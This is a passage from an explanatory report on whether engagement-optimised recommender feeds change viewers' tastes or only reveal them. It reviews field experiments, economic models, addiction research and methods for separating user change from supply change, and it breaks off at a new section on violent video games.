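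Escalation can't occur in this model, because watching one option has no effect on the appeal of any other. In the previous section's toy model, every video raised the viewer's tolerance for all of them. Real viewers are probably somewhere in between, since habituation carries over partly to similar stimuli. Someone tired of street fights may be a little tired of boxing too, in which case it's best to switch to something quite different.

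*Modeling User Exploration Saturation* (Ayiku, Emebo and Osei, 2026) used records of film ratings and music listening to test whether more varied recommendations more often included the item a user chose next. The benefit of variety often leveled off or reversed, and did so sooner for users with short histories. Because the study relied on past records, it couldn't show how people would have reacted to a more varied feed.

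### The sleep-reminder experiment

The most striking evidence for preference discovery comes from a test of bedtime reminders on one of China's largest short-video platforms, which has more than 400 million daily users. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied the test in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*. In spring 2022, the platform had 28 celebrities record friendly clips, mostly under 30 seconds long, telling viewers it was late and time to sleep. It randomly assigned 10 percent of its users to a treatment group. From April 29 to May 6, whenever these users opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m., the system added a small bonus to the clips' ranking scores. The bonus ended for each user once one clip had appeared in their feed.

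Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 treated users with 100,000 controls. About 18 percent of the treated group received a clip, compared with 2 percent of the controls. During the campaign, the treated group's late-night use was 14.75 percent higher than the control group's, and its total use was 2.18 percent higher. The campaign's ranking change did not apply to live streams, and live-stream viewing stayed the same.

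Since most treated users never received a clip, the effect on those who did must have been much larger than the average effect. Luo and colleagues estimate that a clip raised late-night use by 93 percent among users who received one because of the campaign. They calculate this relative to average late-night use across the whole sample, including the roughly one-third who never opened the app at those hours. The increase was probably smaller relative to what the recipients, who were already late-night users, usually watched.

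The effects continued after the clips stopped. On a weekly measure, late-night use was 13.8 percent higher in the campaign week, 6.9 percent higher a week later and 3.6 percent higher in the eighth week after the campaign. The effect on total use fell to just under 1 percent and was no longer detectable by week seven.

Luo and colleagues think the campaign accidentally corrected the recommender's estimates of what some users liked. If a system underestimates a user's interest in celebrities, it shows them few celebrity videos and so collects little evidence of the error. Small signals may not be enough to change its recommendations. The bonus forced the system to show a celebrity clip, some users responded well, and the system then changed what it recommended. On this reading, those users already wanted such videos before the campaign.

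Their data on content categories suggest that the feed changed well beyond the clips themselves. The table shows relative changes in some categories' share of recommendations, compared with the control group.

| Category | Share of control group's feed | Campaign week | Following eight weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 3.92% | +3.85% | +3.89% |
| Anime and comics | 3.19% | +2.19% | +2.45% |
| Celebrity entertainment | 2.03% | +1.46% | +0.58% |
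| Film and TV shows | 9.63% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Music | 3.80% | −1.26% | −1.00% |
| Books | 1.26% | −2.42% | −2.41% |

Of the 38 categories, those that had appeared most in celebrity fans' feeds before the experiment tended to gain the most. Users also became more likely to watch recommended videos in most categories, including those unrelated to celebrities. Luo and colleagues take this as a sign that the system had become better at picking videos within each category. They argue that if the clips had worked as advertising for celebrities, the increase should have been concentrated in related categories.

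Luo and colleagues also divided users into fifths by how much celebrity content the system had recommended to them before the campaign. The celebrity share of recommendations rose most in the second and third fifths from the top, by 1.13 and 1.71 percent. It barely changed in the top fifth and rose 0.62 percent in each of the bottom two. They expected this pattern, reasoning that the system's estimates of users' tastes were already good at both ends and had the most room to improve in the middle.

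One argument against habit formation as the explanation is that a habit would make people repeat their old viewing patterns, whereas the campaign rearranged the whole feed. If the clips had worked through novelty or persuasion, the effect should have worn off quickly and been limited mainly to the clips and similar content.

### Did the users change, or the algorithm?

The category results only loosely fit the view that the system discovered tastes people already had. If it had discovered an under-served taste for celebrities, celebrity videos should have gained the most, but games gained far more. Music declined and film and TV didn't clearly change, even though most of the celebrities were actors or singers. The differences between the fifths are also small enough that they could be due to chance.

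The argument against habit formation applies only to habits about *what* to watch. Users could instead have formed a habit of being on the app at 2 a.m. The recommender takes the time of day into account, and people may want different things at night, so more late-night viewing could by itself have brought more games and fewer books into the feed. This would also explain why the effect on late-night use lasted longest. Luo and colleagues concede that they can't fully rule out another possibility, that users became more attached to the platform in general, though the lack of any effect on live streams makes this less likely.

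After the campaign, the platform could have frozen the algorithm for half of each group, ranking their videos with the model and user profiles from before April 29. If treated users with frozen feeds had returned to the same late-night use as controls with frozen feeds, that would have shown that the lasting effect depended on what the algorithm had learned. If they had kept watching more late at night than those controls, that would have shown that the users themselves had changed, whether in their habits or their tastes.

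Even if the effect had vanished in the frozen feeds, that wouldn't prove the taste came first. An updated feed might have uncovered an old liking for celebrities or created a new one over eight weeks of extra exposure. To tell these apart, researchers would need to know what the users would have chosen before the campaign if the platform had offered them the choice.

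## The view that engagement misreads what people want, whether or not it changes

The arguments so far disagree about whether a feed creates tastes or finds existing ones, but most assume that people engage with what they want. A third view rejects that assumption. A viewer might watch street fights every night and wish each time that they had gone to bed, even though their tastes stay the same all year. On this view, the main error is treating behavior as preference, and any drift in tastes makes that error worse.

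Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to a party host who notices that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, but the guest may have been hoping that someone would take it away. They assume that the platform, like the host, only wants to please. The platform still goes wrong because it sees what people consume but not how much they benefit from it.

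### A user with two systems

In their model, two systems control how a user scrolls through a stream of items. The impulsive system reacts only to the current item. If that item appeals to it, the user goes on to the next without considering whether to leave. The deliberate system looks ahead and decides whether to open the app at all, but it can end a session only when the current item doesn't appeal to the impulsive system. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the deliberate system's preferences as the user's actual ones.

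The result depends on four quantities:

- **v̄** is the average value of an item to the deliberate system while it still wants more.
- **W** is the value of whatever else the user could be doing.
- **q** is the probability, after each item, that the deliberate system still wants more.
- **p** is the probability that an item grabs the impulsive system. Kleinberg and colleagues call this moreishness.

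A session has two phases. While the deliberate system still wants more, each item brings a net gain of v̄ − W, and this phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average. Afterward the user keeps scrolling only because the impulsive system does. This adds p/(1 − p) items on average, and each one costs W. Adding the phases together gives

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected value to the user = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

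If the expected value is negative, the user stays away and both figures are zero.

Suppose W = 1, v̄ = 1.5 and q = 0.9. The user wants ten videos on average and gains 0.5 from each, for a total of 5. If the platform raises p to 0.8, the user watches 0.8/0.2 = 4 more videos and loses 1 on each, so the total falls to 1. The table compares this with other changes to the feed.

| Feed | Videos the user wants | Extra videos | Session length | Value to the user |
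|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, p = 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| More moreish, p = 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 4 |
| More moreish still, p = 0.8 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| Too moreish, p = 0.9 | user stays away | user stays away | 0 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer, p = 0 and q ≈ 0.93 | 14 | 0 | 14 | 7 |

The platform sees 14-video sessions from both the user who gains 7 and the user who gains 1, so it cannot tell from session length alone which feed it has built. If it keeps raising p, sessions get longer until the user abruptly quits. With these numbers, the longest sessions come at p = 5/6, when the user watches 15 videos and gains nothing. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the setting that maximizes engagement always leaves the user with zero value.

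Moreish content can also be good. If raising p also makes the videos more valuable, with v̄ = 1.5 + 0.4p, the user's total rises from 5 at p = 0 to 6 at p = 0.5, then falls to 4.2 at p = 0.8. Up to a point, the platform serves the user well by following engagement.

The user's preferences are the same in every row of the table, and only the content differs. Formal models of addiction include the effect of past consumption on later demand, but Kleinberg and colleagues deliberately leave it out. Their model therefore shows that engagement can mislead without any habituation or drift. It cannot show how often this happens, because that depends on how moreish real feeds are.

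### Wanting and liking

Psychologists have a more specific account of how people come to pursue things that do them little good. In 1993 Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge proposed that wanting, the drive to seek an experience, and liking, the pleasure taken in it, depend on different processes in the brain. Dopamine, a chemical messenger, drives wanting but not liking. In vulnerable people, repeated drug use can make the dopamine system overreact to reminders of the drug for months or even years after they quit. Wanting then grows while liking stays the same or declines.

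Robinson and Berridge (2024) review the evidence in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*. Rats that had lost 98 to 99 percent of the dopamine in the relevant brain areas never ate or drank voluntarily, but when researchers put a sweet solution in their mouths, they licked their lips as normal rats do. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue food harder, with no sign that they enjoyed it more. In another experiment, researchers stimulated a different brain region, the amygdala, whenever rats came across a rod that gave them mild shocks. The rats kept returning to touch the rod, and even climbed over a barrier to reach it.

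Studies of people support the same conclusion. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who have too little dopamine, rate sweet drinks as highly as other people do, even when they are apathetic about getting them. Some drugs for the disease stimulate dopamine receptors directly, and up to 45 percent of patients who take them may develop strong new urges, for example to gamble, shop or use the internet. In a ten-year study of drinkers, those who developed alcohol use disorder came to want alcohol more, while their liking for it stayed high and stable.

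Robinson and Berridge devised the theory for drugs, and even among people who try heroin, only 25 to 40 percent become addicted. They now think it also covers some people with behavioral addictions, such as compulsive gamblers whose brains react unusually strongly to gambling cues. *Investigating mood-modification, withdrawal, and sensitization in compulsive sexual behaviour* reports that compulsive users of sexual material wanted it more than other people did but liked it no more. However, both groups wanted and liked the material more as it became more explicit, and the gap in wanting between them did not widen. In a trial with AI companions, discussed later, wanting and liking also diverged. These findings don't make the average person's scrolling an addiction, but they do mean that a strong pull toward something is weak evidence that the person enjoys it.

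If the viewer who chose car chases in January and street fights in December now has different tastes, they enjoy the fights more than they used to and would choose them for tomorrow evening as well as for right now. If they instead have a stronger craving, the thumbnail of a fight sets off an urge to watch, but the fight is no more fun than before. They may still pick it over a car chase when both are on the screen. A simple choice test would then record a changed preference, although the viewer might choose the chase if they had to decide a day ahead.

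The viewer may also have a habit they would rather lose. They open the app in bed and watch whatever fight comes up, with little urge and little pleasure. Robinson and Berridge retell a story about the psychologist Edwin Guthrie, who was telling a visitor that eating an apple was a splendid way to avoid smoking. Guthrie had finished his apple and started smoking without noticing, until the visitor pointed it out.

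A viewer may click on fight videos out of taste, craving or habit, and the clicks can look the same in usage data. Showing the viewer more fights is clearly better for them only if their taste has changed.

### How much phone use people would rather avoid

In *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song tried to measure how much more people use their phones than they would choose to in advance. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones. An app recorded the time participants spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

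To test for habit, the researchers offered a randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. They cut their use by 56 minutes a day, or 39 percent. They still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. Using the apps less had lowered their later use, as expected if use is habit-forming.

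To test for self-control problems, the researchers gave another random group a tool for setting daily limits on each app. A new limit took effect the next day, and in most cases participants could not immediately override it. Nobody paid them to use the tool, but 78 percent set limits that constrained their use and kept those limits into the final weeks. The group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent, over 12 weeks. On average, participants were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks.

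Allcott and colleagues then fitted an economic model to these results. It implies that without self-control problems people would use the apps 48 minutes (31 percent) less a day. This is more than twice the effect of the limits, because time that someone fails to resist today makes them want more tomorrow. This counts against the claim that changes in users merely aggravate an existing problem, since by these estimates habit more than doubles the overuse. But the change is in how much time people spend, and the experiment didn't measure whether they moved to stronger content.

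People also vary widely around that average. *Digital addiction* (2026), a policy brief by the same three economists, reports that self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22 percent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 percent. About 42 percent did not want to change how much they used their phones. The brief also notes that people can overuse a product and still get a lot out of it.

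The 31 percent figure may not hold in other settings, because the experiment studied volunteers early in the pandemic, before short videos became so popular. It also guided people toward limits that matched their stated ideal, which probably increased the effect. The long-run estimate relies on simplifying assumptions about demand. Even so, by this estimate self-control problems do not account for about two-thirds of use, so behavior is still a useful guide to what people want.

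### Asking users about their feeds

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025), an audit of Twitter (now X), compared engagement with what users said they wanted. The researchers recruited 806 users in February 2023 and collected, for each user, the first ten tweets the engagement-based feed would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked questions about every tweet, including whether the user wanted to see tweets like it.

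Users rated the algorithm's choices slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations (0.2 is conventionally considered a small effect). But they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than those in the chronological feed. The algorithm's political tweets also expressed much more anger, by 0.75 standard deviations. Twitter's own tests had shown that the engagement-based feed increased the time people spent on the platform, but the extra time did not mean that people wanted the political tweets it selected.

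This supports a narrower claim than the strongest form of the third view. Ranking by engagement matched people's wishes poorly for political content, where anger gives people a reason to reply. For other content, it did about as well as chronological order. The audit covered a single point in time, so it can't show whether preferences drift. Its participants came from a crowd-working site and were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general.

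In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap using people's values. They asked 715 American users of X how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring, and used a language model to identify those values in posts. People tended to follow accounts that expressed their own values (average correlation 0.30), but the algorithm tended to promote posts that did not (correlation −0.15).

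Users' likes and reposts matched their values fairly well, but their replies barely did, and for Democrats the correlation between replies and values was slightly negative. X has given predicted replies up to 27 times the weight of predicted likes. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people reply to posts to argue with them and that the algorithm then shows them more such posts, but they have not yet tested this causally. A post that doesn't match someone's values may also still be one they want to see, since someone who cares about kindness may want to read about cruelty.

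Facebook had described the same conflict years earlier, in terms closer to the question of escalation. On November 15, 2018, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told reporters that people seem to engage more with content as it gets closer to what the company's rules prohibit, as Bloomberg News reported in *Facebook changes algorithm to reduce viral posts* (2018). In a note on the subject, excerpted by the blog fulcra, he wrote that people do this on average wherever Facebook draws the line, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content."

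If so, a ranking system that learns from engagement will favor material near the line even for people who have never grown used to anything. A feed could become more violent while its viewers still disliked violence as much as ever. Zuckerberg was summarizing internal research, and the finding helped justify the policy Facebook was announcing of showing borderline posts to fewer people. Meta, as the company is now called, wrote in 2025 that it makes such posts, including gory images, less visible to people who prefer not to see them.

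### The case for trusting behavior

Defenders of revealed preference reply that surveys are biased too. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that economists often give more weight to choices than to survey answers, partly because people may give the answers they think a researcher wants. Someone who has just watched a bloody video may say they disliked it because enjoying it would be embarrassing. Facebook's finding could partly reflect this kind of bias.

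People can also be wrong about their own choices. Robinson and Berridge describe an experiment in which cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. The users insisted that both were placebos and that they had tried them equally, but they had pressed the cocaine button more. The button presses were a more accurate record of the users' choices than their own accounts, but they didn't show what the users enjoyed, because the dose was too low to give them any detectable pleasure.

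Ranking by stated preferences can have unwelcome effects too. When Milli and colleagues took the tweets they had collected and reordered them by what users said they wanted, the feeds became less angry and less partisan. This was almost entirely because the feeds had fewer tweets from the other political side and fewer attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. The researchers had only about 20 tweets per user to choose from, so a platform with more civil posts available might do better.

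The phone experiment is harder to dismiss as a survey problem, because setting a limit and giving up money to keep it are choices, just as scrolling is. The conflict is between what people choose for tomorrow and what they then do. Since both are behavior, we can't decide which should count simply by trusting behavior. Kleinberg and colleagues favor the plan, but a person planning in the morning may underestimate how much they will enjoy an idle evening.

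The effects on well-being modestly support the planners. Participants paid to cut back scored 0.09 standard deviations higher on a well-being index, mainly because they could concentrate better. Those with the limit tool scored 0.04 higher, which could have been due to chance. Both groups reported less compulsive phone use and said their screen time was closer to their ideal.

Platforms need not rely on engagement alone. According to Milli and colleagues, experts from seven large platforms agreed at a workshop that many companies already use predicted survey answers in ranking, and that doing so can bring more users back. Engagement still dominates, partly because clicks are plentiful and survey answers are rare. The scarcity of survey answers also limits the remedies for reward design discussed later.

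## How to tell a changed preference from its look-alikes

If violent clips make up a growing share of what someone watches, their preferences may have changed, but at least seven other explanations fit the same usage data. The table applies them to the viewer whose feed moved from car chases in January to street fights in June and shootings in December.

| What changed instead | How it could happen | How to check |
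|---|---|---|
| The supply | Creators upload more violent clips, so every feed contains more of them. | Compare the viewer with similar people who get a different feed in the same months. |
| What the algorithm knows | The system detects a taste for fights that the viewer already had in January. | Offer everyone the same clips, without personalization. |
| Who is watching | People who dislike violence leave, which raises the average among those who stay. | Follow the same people throughout, and count those who leave. |
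| The viewer's passing state | The viewer is tired of car chases this week, or wants excitement on a dull evening. | Test again after a pause. |
| What the viewer knows | The viewer discovers a channel of staged fights that they would have enjoyed in January too. | Describe all the options to everyone before they choose. |
| The rating scale | After months of shootings, the viewer calls a street fight "mild". | Ask for choices between clips as well as ratings. |
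| Leftovers in the account | The viewer followed ten fight channels in June, and their clips keep arriving. | Test outside the account. |

New information is hard to separate from a new taste because both change what the viewer picks. Leftovers from earlier use are easy to overlook, such as followed accounts, which come up again in a later discussion of an experiment on X.

### Past exposure and lasting differences between people

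People who have watched violent clips are more likely to watch more of them. Labor economists have long had to explain a similar pattern in employment, where people who worked last year are more likely to work this year. Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, distinguishes two explanations. In true state dependence, the experience changes people, so an otherwise identical person who hadn't had it would behave differently. In spurious state dependence, people already differed before the experience, and their past behavior only reflects that difference.

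Heckman illustrates this with urns of red and black balls. Each person repeatedly draws a ball from their own urn and puts it back. A red ball means the event happens, such as watching a violent clip. If the urns have different mixes that never change, a person's past draws help predict their next one, even though no draw affects any other. If the urns start out identical but every red draw adds more red balls, each red draw makes later red draws more likely.

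Past choices can strongly predict later ones even when nobody's preferences change. Suppose half of all viewers choose a violent clip 10 percent of the time, the other half choose one 50 percent of the time, and these rates never change. Among people whose last clip was violent, 43 percent will choose another violent one, compared with 24 percent of everyone else. An analyst who pooled all these viewers in one regression would attribute the 19-point gap to watching violence, when it comes entirely from having two kinds of viewer.

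One remedy is to compare each person with their own average. In the example, each viewer's probability would stay at 10 or 50 percent however many violent clips they had watched. But this comparison fails if people also change for unrelated reasons, as teenagers do when they become more sensation-seeking. Heckman illustrates such change with an urn in which some balls are swapped at random between draws, regardless of the color drawn. In data on married women's employment, unmeasured differences between the women changed in this way and faded with time. Past work still made current work more likely for women past their childbearing years, but estimates with poorer controls greatly overstated its effect.

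Recommender systems make it harder to tell whether a preference has changed, because they choose what people see to match their tastes. Chaney (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, points out that users' preferences influence both what the system recommends and what users then do. The system also learns from data that its earlier recommendations have shaped. According to *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024), this kind of feedback can bias a system even if preferences never change.

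Existing tastes can account for much of what looks like the effect of recommendations. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025) fitted a model to the viewing of two million American Netflix users. It compared how likely a user was to watch a title that Netflix had recommended to them with how likely an average user was to watch it without a recommendation. Just over half of the difference (51.3 percent) arose because the targeted users were more likely to watch the title anyway. Another 41.9 percent arose because they responded more strongly to the recommendation than an average user would, and only 6.8 percent came from the effect that a recommendation has on anyone. Attributing the whole difference to the recommendations would therefore overestimate their effect by about a factor of two.

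Zielnicki and colleagues' model can't show whether Netflix changes people's tastes. It estimates each user's current taste from their viewing history, and the team says it was more interested in modeling how preferences evolve than in separating the influence of past choices from stable differences between people. *Individual Heterogeneity and State Dependence* (2014), a history of the problem, concludes that researchers cannot separate the two.

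Random assignment avoids much of this difficulty. If chance decides who gets the more violent feed, the two groups start with the same mix of tastes, apart from chance differences. A later difference between them must come from the feed, but it could still be a difference in the supply of content, the account or the users themselves.

### What each measure misses

The simplest way to look for a change in users is to have them rate the same clips before and after. Suppose a viewer rates a car chase 8 out of 10 and a street fight 5 in January, then rates them 6 and 5 in December. Either the chase has lost appeal or the viewer has become a harsher judge, but the viewer would presumably still choose the chase over the fight. Ratings of 6 for the chase and 7 for the fight would be stronger evidence of a changed preference, because no consistent change in how someone uses the scale can reverse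 the order of two clips.

Choices from a common menu measure preferences more directly. Everyone is offered the same clips, with the same thumbnails in the same order, and then watches what they pick. This removes differences in supply and personalization, but it can't distinguish a taste from a momentary craving unless people also choose for a later day. The result also depends on the menu. If a viewer has come to prefer street fights to car chases but still prefers comedies to both, a menu that includes comedies would show no change.

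Testing a preference can also change it. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022) models users whose tastes respond to recommendations. It notes that a system learns about a preference by recommending something, which can change the preference. A researcher can limit this effect by keeping the test short and giving both groups the same one.

Willingness to pay measures how strong a preference is as well as which way it points. Chen and Yang (2018), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, measured it with a standard procedure. Participants state the most they would pay, the researchers draw a price at random, and participants buy at that price if it is within their limit. Stating a false limit can't benefit them and may leave them worse off. But what people will pay also depends on their income and on everything else that comes with the product. In this study, participants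 bid for software that gave them access to foreign news sites, but also to Google and YouTube.

In a craving, wanting rises but enjoyment doesn't. Researchers can identify one by asking someone how much they want to watch another fight and, afterward, how much they enjoyed it, though people can misreport both.

Heart rate and skin conductance, a measure of sweating, are harder to fake. They can show that a response has weakened, but not what the viewer now wants. The same rise in heart rate can accompany fear or delight.

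No single measure is enough, and researchers also need to repeat the measurement later to see whether a change lasts.

### The post-period test

Google faced a similar measurement problem with advertising. If a search page shows many poor ads, people may learn to ignore ads, which the company calls ads blindness. If the ads are good, people may learn to pay more attention to them, which it calls sightedness. An ordinary experiment does not separate these changes in users from the immediate effect of the page.

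Suppose people shown a page crowded with ads click on 2 percent of them, while people shown the usual page click on 3 percent. The extra ads may be worse, or people shown the crowded page may have stopped looking at ads. Showing everyone the usual page helps separate these explanations. If people who previously had the crowded page now click on 2.8 percent of the ads and the others still click on 3 percent, the remaining 0.2-point difference comes from a change in the users.

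This is a post-period test. In Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang's *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, the design has three stages:

1. In the pre-period, both groups get the usual page, to check that they behave alike.
2. In the treatment period, one group gets the changed page, often for about three months.
3. In the post-period, both groups get the usual page again, and any difference comes from what they experienced before.

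The Google team had also considered separating the two effects with a statistical model, but found it "basically impossible". Seasons and software updates alter how people respond to a page, and even a small shift of that kind can obscure the gradual change in users.

A post-period test gives no results until the treatment ends. Google therefore added a second group, drawn afresh each day from a large pool of people who nearly always got the usual page. On any given day, this group and the long-term treatment group saw the same changed page. The groups differed systematically only in what they had seen before, so the researchers could track how the long-term group's behavior changed while the experiment was still running. Google called this design a cookie-day experiment because it recognized users by cookies, the small files that identify a browser to a website.

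In ten experiments with different numbers and rankings of ads, people's tendency to click changed quickly at first and then leveled off. Habituation has a similar curve, but repetition alone doesn't explain these results. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) reports that whether people became less willing to click ("blindness") or more willing ("sightedness") depended on the quality of the ads they had already seen or clicked on. People became more willing to click when the ads were relevant and led to useful pages. They seem to have learned what to expect from ads, which doesn't necessarily mean that what they like changed.

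Short tests can suggest that more ads bring in more money, but Hohnhold and colleagues found strong long-term effects on smartphone users, who were learning to ignore the ads. These findings led Google to cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, and the researchers report that both users and the business benefited.

Other companies have found long-term effects of very different sizes. LinkedIn used a version of the daily design for ads in its feed, with about a million members in each fixed group and 50 million in the randomly changing one. *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed* (Yan, Tiwana and colleagues, 2019) found that members who kept getting more ads became less likely to click on them. But this gradual effect was much smaller than the immediate one, and most of the long-term effects were still developing after three months. For *Measuring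 Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (2024), Goli, Huang and colleagues kept almost 35 million listeners of the music service Pandora in groups with different amounts of advertising for 21 months. Listeners were about three times as sensitive to ads as a short experiment would have suggested. That figure includes people's annoyance at the ads they were still hearing, so it isn't purely a change in the listeners.

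Researchers also lose track of people in long experiments. The Microsoft paper *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* warns about unstable cookies and survivorship bias. People who delete their cookies look like new visitors, and if a treatment drives some people away, those who remain no longer match the control group. Hohnhold and colleagues doubt that such biases explain their results, partly because ad quality predicted the changes and there is little reason for it to predict which cookies survive.

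After an experiment on a recommender system, switching everyone to the same algorithm doesn't ensure that both groups see the same content, because the system has a different history for each user. This makes the lasting effect of the sleep reminders that Luo and colleagues studied hard to interpret. A clean comparison would show both groups the same clips after the treatment, or at least remove what the system learned and any accounts users followed during it.

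### Paying people to try different news

Two field experiments come close to a post-period test of demand for news. In both, researchers paid people to use a news source they normally ignored, then checked whether they kept using it after the payments ended. Demand lasted in one and mostly disappeared in the other.

In November 2015, Chen and Yang recruited about 1,800 students at two universities in Beijing, where the government blocks many foreign news sites. They randomly selected some of the students who weren't already bypassing censorship and gave them a free 18-month subscription to software for doing so. Only 55 percent of those who got the software alone activated it, and they spent almost no time on foreign news. Ignored messages don't explain the low activation rate, because 86 percent of students who won a free video-streaming account in the same way activated it within a week.

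Another group got the software along with four months of encouragement. For the first two months, newsletters told these students about blocked news sites, which had little effect. The students then got four quizzes whose answers were on the front page of the *New York Times*' Chinese edition, and they earned $2.50 for each correct set of answers. Students who had activated the software now spent an average of 5.6 minutes a week on the site.

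The encouraged students kept reading after the quizzes ended. Over the following year or so, they spent 3.4 minutes a week more on the site than students who had received only the software, counting those who never activated it as zero. The amount they were willing to pay for uncensored access rose by $1.05 a month, or 34 percent. When the free subscriptions ran out, 23 percent of the encouraged students paid to renew, a significantly higher share than in the software-only group.

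Knowing that the site existed hadn't been enough, so the students seem to have learned something from using it. They came to trust foreign news more and to think it added more to what they could read at home. Chen and Yang prefer the explanation that the students had underestimated foreign news and corrected their estimate. If so, their taste for informative news may have stayed the same, and the lasting demand came from new information.

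Habit could also have played a part. The students read much more in weeks of major censored news, such as the release of the Panama Papers, when they read for more than twice as long as average. But the share who visited regularly changed much less from week to week, as one would expect if checking the site had become routine. Chen and Yang acknowledge that they didn't design the experiment to distinguish changed beliefs from changed preferences, but they note that habit alone wouldn't necessarily have made students think better of foreign news.

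The political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla told Picot in *Priority Theme Spotlight* that this experiment inspired theirs. They used data from internet-connected televisions to find households that watched a lot of Fox News, a conservative American channel, and very little of its more liberal competitors. They randomly chose about 40 percent of the 763 viewers willing to take part and offered them $15 an hour to watch CNN for four weeks in September 2020. To check that these viewers were watching, the researchers quizzed them, and the average score was 12.4 out of 15.

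*When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too* (Lempinen, 2022) reports that Fox viewers who were paid to watch CNN watched 5.8 hours of it a week. Three days after the payments ended, they took the pandemic more seriously than the control group did, were more supportive of voting by mail and thought less of Fox. Their opinion of CNN had not improved.

Lempinen reports that after two months the viewers had almost completely returned to their earlier viewing habits and political opinions. The researchers were a little more cautious in an early version of their paper, quoted by the fact-checking site Truth or Fiction. They found no statistically significant rise in CNN viewing in the television data after the study and little sign of a long-run change in Fox viewing, but some evidence that some participants kept watching CNN. Kalla told Yale Alumni Magazine that most viewers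 had gone back to Fox, but described the later data as inconclusive. Any lasting change was therefore probably small.

The two results may differ because the Chinese students decided that foreign news was better than they had expected, whereas the Fox viewers learned facts from CNN without coming to like it more. But other differences between the experiments could also matter. The students had four months of encouragement, and continuing took them only a few minutes a week. The Fox viewers had four weeks, and continuing would have meant giving up hours of a channel they had watched for about 14 hours a week. Several weeks of heavy exposure can change what people believe while barely changing what they choose to watch.

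### Dividing a difference between users and supply

Suppose a platform randomly assigns users to an engagement-optimized feed or, as a control, a chronological one. After six months, intense items make up 35 percent of the optimized group's views and 22 percent of the control group's, a gap of 13 points. These numbers are invented. Offering both groups the same menu of items would separate the part of the gap caused by differences in what the feeds show from the part that remains when the choices are the same.

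The researchers now give both groups the same menu, with the same mix of items as the control feed. The optimized group chooses an intense item 25 percent of the time and the control group 22 percent. On this menu, a change in the users accounts for 3 points of the 13-point gap. The other 10 points disappear when the optimized feed is removed, so they came from what the feed supplied, including how the algorithm ordered and targeted the items.

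The division depends partly on the menu. Suppose the researchers also test both groups on a menu that resembles the optimized feed, with these results:

| Group | Menu like the control feed | Menu like the optimized feed |
|---|---|---|
| Control group | 22% | 31% |
| Optimized group | 25% | 35% |
| Difference between users | 3 points | 4 points |

On the second menu, users account for 4 points and supply for 9. People with a slightly stronger taste for intense material have more chances to act on that taste when more such material is available. Both answers are valid, so researchers should report which menu they used.

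To test whether the difference lasts, the researchers could give both groups the control feed for the next two months and then have them choose from the first menu again. If the optimized group still picks intense items 25 percent of the time and the control group 22 percent, the difference has persisted after the optimized feed ended. If both groups are at 22 percent, the earlier difference was temporary, as it would be with habituation that fades after a pause. Even a lasting difference could come from something people learned, so the researchers would also need to ask what participants now know and enjoy.

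Small differences between users take large samples to detect. If p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' probabilities of choosing an intense item, the number of people needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5 percent risk of finding a difference when there is none, and the 0.84 to an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference that exists. With p₁ = 0.25 and p₂ = 0.22, the formula gives about 3,130 people per group if each makes one choice. A standard correction for counting whole people raises the figure to roughly 3,200.

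The retest may need many more people, because detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many. If the difference has shrunk to 2 points, detecting it takes about 7,000 people per group, and a 1-point difference takes more than 27,000. People also drop out. About 24 percent of Chen and Yang's students were missing from the final survey, and a study that lost the same share would have to start with about 4,200 people per group to end up with 3,200.

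Having each person make several choices reduces the number of people needed, but the gain is limited because one person's choices tend to resemble each other. If the correlation between them is 0.3, ten choices each would reduce the number from 3,200 to about 1,200, and more choices could never bring it below 960. A laboratory study with a hundred people could therefore easily miss a 3-point change in taste, while a large platform could detect one in an afternoon if it gave everyone the same menu.

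## Does violent media dull the audience's response?

The argument that habituation leads to preference drift starts with the claim that people respond less to violent material as they see more of it. Researchers have tested this mostly with video games. People who have just played a violent game often react less to violent pictures and footage, but two experiments in which people played for weeks found no lasting change.

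### Weaker responses minutes after playing

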